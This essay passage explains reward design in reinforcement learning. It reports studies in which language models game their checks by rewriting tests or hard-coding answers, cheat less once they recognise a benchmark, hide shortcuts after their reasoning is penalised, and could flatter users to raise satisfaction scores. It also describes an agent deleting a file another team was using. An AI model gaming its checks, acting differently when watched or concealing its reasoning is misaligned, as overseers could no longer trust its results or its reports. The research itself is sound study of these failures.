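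| Trips | Dumps the box once in 10,000 trips | Dumps the box once in 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Practically 100% |

The wider search probably finds the passage sooner too. But dumping the box earns more reward than using the passage, so training will favour dumping.

With language models, the difficulty of the problem also matters. Suppose a model tampers with the tests in one of every 10,000 attempts at a coding problem, and the tampering works. If the model solves the problem honestly once in 100 attempts, training reinforces about 100 honest solutions for each case of tampering. If it solves the problem honestly only once in a million attempts, tampering earns the reward 100 times as often as honest work. A flawed checker therefore does the most harm on hard problems, which are also where developers most need exploration.

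### Reward hacking in language models

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes this happening in two small models that could solve few of their medium and hard programming problems honestly but could rewrite the tests. At first they wrote new tests that still checked something, with little success, and then they went back to solving the problems. Later they replaced the tests with print statements, which can't fail, and mostly did this for the rest of training. The same three phases appeared in all five repetitions with each model.

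Hacking can also spread to tasks outside training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could override the program that checked their work, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. The hacking rate of one 7-billion-parameter coding model rose from 4% before training to 41% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning caused part of this rise, but reinforcement learning increased hacking in all three models tested. On HumanEval, the models mostly hard-coded answers to the tests they could see. This was a different trick from the one used in training, so they had apparently learned a general tendency to satisfy the checker.

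Some models learn reward hacking less easily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily apply a hack from one problem to another. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models did so much more readily after fine-tuning.

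*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether teaching a GPT-OSS model good character before training it on coding tasks with exploitable rewards would prevent reward hacking. The researchers then tested the model on tasks whose checks contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. The character training did not prevent the hacking.

Frontier models now differ widely in how often they game a task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

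A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the findings tentative, and they come from a single task.

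### What a correct answer shows about the reasoning

As Wen and colleagues explained, training tends to favour correct reasoning if the checker judges answers correctly. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) instead investigated whether the model uses the reasoning it writes.

They cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens and measured the probability pₖ that the model then gave to its eventual answer. The causal importance of the reasoning is

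CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% before it writes anything and stays there, CIR is zero. If the probability is 20% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second, CIR is about 0.14 (with natural logarithms).

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning. Another model reads the reasoning with the answer removed and tries to work out the answer, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is the share of cases where the two attempts agree.

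Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with RLVR on each of 40 tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was more or less fixed before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers then repeated the training without written reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, the model that answered directly did about as well as the one that reasoned, and was five points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the model that reasoned finished about 18 points ahead.

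If guessing is unlikely to work, a correct answer is therefore good evidence that a model can do a task. It is weaker evidence that the model's written steps produced the answer. These models were small, and many of the tasks were short puzzles, such as rotating a grid of numbers. A model is probably less able to solve a long mathematical problem without relying on its written steps.

### Tasks that no program can check

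No program can reliably decide whether an essay is insightful or whether a research question is worth a year's work, so developers train on substitutes for human judgement.

A reward model is the neural network that supplies the score in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gives each response a score r, and its training makes these scores predict people's choices between pairs of responses:

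probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a reward model scores response A one point higher than response B, it predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The reward model was trained only on responses that people compared, so its scores become less reliable as the language model learns to produce unfamiliar text. OpenAI warned in 2016 that a learned reward could contain regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

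In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues measured how quality falls when training pushes too hard on such a score. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell, roughly following

d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks at a distance of about 4.5 and is back where it started at about 12. The smaller model's score can keep rising throughout, so developers who watch only that score won't notice the fall.

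A rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria, which a language model usually checks one by one. A rubric for an essay on the causes of the First World War might give a point for each of ten causes. An essay that argues carefully about six causes gets 6 points, while a list of ten sentences that each name a cause gets 10. Adding a criterion for "depth of argument" helps, but then the reward depends on what the grader counts as depth.

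Developers can also use a language model as a judge, asking it which of two responses is better or whether an answer matches a reference. Yulai Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that such judges sometimes accepted answers that contained only a stock opening such as "Thought process:". They noticed the problem when a model in training started to write little else. Other errors are less obvious. The models in Epoch AI's tests preferred their own work to better work by people, so training on their verdicts could reinforce faults the models share.

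Training with a reward model can improve how people rate a language model's responses. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. But developers have to limit how long they train with reward models. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

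There is less evidence from human judges about rubrics and model judges, because studies often grade the trained model with another rubric or another model. If the graders used in training and testing both reward length or confident wording, the test will show an improvement that people might not see. Epoch AI's tests of real work suggest that automatic scores can miss large differences between models. Hong reports that people who graded the work by hand put Claude Fable 5.2 well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The comparison can't show which training rewards caused the gap, since the models differ in many other ways.

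### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton would replace such judgements with grounded rewards, which measure an action's results. Their scheme for adjusting these rewards has two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns a policy that maximises a reward built from measurements. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts how the reward combines them:

choose w to maximise U(π_w), where π_w maximises expected r_w

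Here r_w is the reward with adjustable settings w, π_w is the policy the agent learns from it, and U is the user's satisfaction with the results. A little feedback about w could then guide a large amount of trial and error.

They don't give a formula for their example of a fitness reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, but a simple one could be

(70 − resting heart rate) + 2 × hours of sleep + w × thousands of steps

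Suppose the agent can recommend three plans, with these invented results:

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Daily steps | Reward with w = 1 | Reward with w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular running | 66 | 7.5 hours | 9,000 | 28 | 21.3 |
| Walking to exhaustion | 67 | 6 hours | 22,000 | 37 | 20.5 |
| A drug that slows the heart | 55 | 7 hours | 6,000 | 35 | 30.5 |

With w = 1, the agent recommends walking to exhaustion. The user complains of sore knees, and the upper level reduces w to 0.25. Running now scores higher than walking, as the user wanted, but taking beta blockers scores higher than both. The drug lowers the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. The user might not complain about that for months, because the numbers look excellent.

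Silver and Sutton defend the scheme by arguing that people correct one another in much the same way. For example, a manager who notices staff gaming a sales target changes the target. Silver and Sutton argue that signs of human concern could change the reward long before an AI turned the whole Earth into paperclips, as in the thought experiment. They also expect an agent that learns continually to notice when its behaviour distresses people. A fixed reward has none of these advantages. But they acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

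*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of rewards unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. It proves that when the agent may use any policy, including random mixtures, a pair is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. So unless the fitness formula ranks every policy exactly as the user's real goal does, some change will raise the score and make the user worse off. The theorem doesn't show that training will find that change. Other unhackable pairs exist when the agent has only a limited set of policies, but wider exploration weakens that protection.

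Repeated correction also has practical problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how experts adjust rewards by hand and found that a reward could be overfitted to one learning algorithm and work less well with another. A fitness reward that works well with today's agent might also fail once the agent gets better at finding loopholes. Similarly, after KataGo's developers patched its weakness in handling large rings, a retrained adversary found a variation of the attack.

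The upper level can be hacked too. If the agent can affect how satisfied the user feels, it can raise U by flattering the user or suggesting easier goals, as well as by improving the user's fitness. The scheme works best for mistakes that the user notices quickly and can undo. Someone who understands the goal still needs to check measurements with slower or hidden effects.

### When a failed try does real damage

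Unlike a lost game of Go, bad advice from a health assistant can hurt somebody before the assistant learns from it. Software agents can also do lasting damage. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test scenario in which an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. Safe exploration is the study of how a learner can try new actions without causing such harm.

The simplest precaution is to let the system make its mistakes in a copy of the real environment. Developers can train a robot in a simulator, or run a software agent on copied files in a sealed-off computer. What the system learns may not transfer if the copy differs from the real thing, and nobody has an accurate copy of a patient or a company.

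A second method gives harm its own budget. The learner maximises expected reward subject to

expected cost ≤ d

where the cost might be the number of collisions and d is the limit. This is easier to control than subtracting a penalty from the reward, because a large enough gain can't buy extra collisions. But the limit applies only on average. If the warehouse allows one collision per 1,000 trips, a cart that makes 200 trips a day may have 73 collisions a year and still meet the limit. Standard training methods may also exceed it while they are learning.

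Shielding is stricter because a separate program checks each action before the cart takes it and blocks any that could break a rule, such as a ban on driving too fast to stop within sensor range. The program needs a reliable model of each action's possible effects. People can instead review risky actions themselves, but they slow the agent down when it takes thousands of steps an hour.

A strict shield would stop the cart from going through the plastic curtain, since the cart can't see what is behind it. The cart would be safe but would never discover the faster passage. A compromise is to expand the known safe area gradually. The cart could push through at walking pace, ready to stop, and speed up only after several uneventful trips. This works if a small version of the risk gives warning of the larger one, but it doesn't help when the first mistake is irreversible.

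Human demonstrations also reduce the danger, because they show a learner many actions that people have already survived. But they can keep the learner close to human strategies, as they did with AlphaStar.

### Reasoning that people can't read

Rewards based only on results don't encourage a model to write clear reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning, and the reasoning in Yu and colleagues' experiments often shrank to a vague plan. Silver and Sutton, who want agents to discover better ways of thinking than human language, accept that such agents may be harder to interpret. People would then find it harder to notice when a model is exploiting its reward.

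Penalising suspicious reasoning can make this worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

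Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety documentation. The run was small and not part of any released model. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, even though the model wrote about hacking less. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the amount of such writing stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the reduction.

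Examples can help keep reasoning readable. For eight tasks on which reasoning had become nearly useless, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's explanations, with the final answers left out, before applying RLVR. With 64 explanations, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and sufficiency at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without explanations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

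The researchers also improved the reasoning without examples by adding either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Accuracy stayed about the same. Like Google's accidental penalty, this change acts directly on the reasoning, but it rewards useful steps rather than punishing admissions. A model could score well on sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also tested a version with any restatement of the question removed, and the improvement remained. A longer run with a stronger model would have more chances to find text that scores well on both measures without explaining anything.
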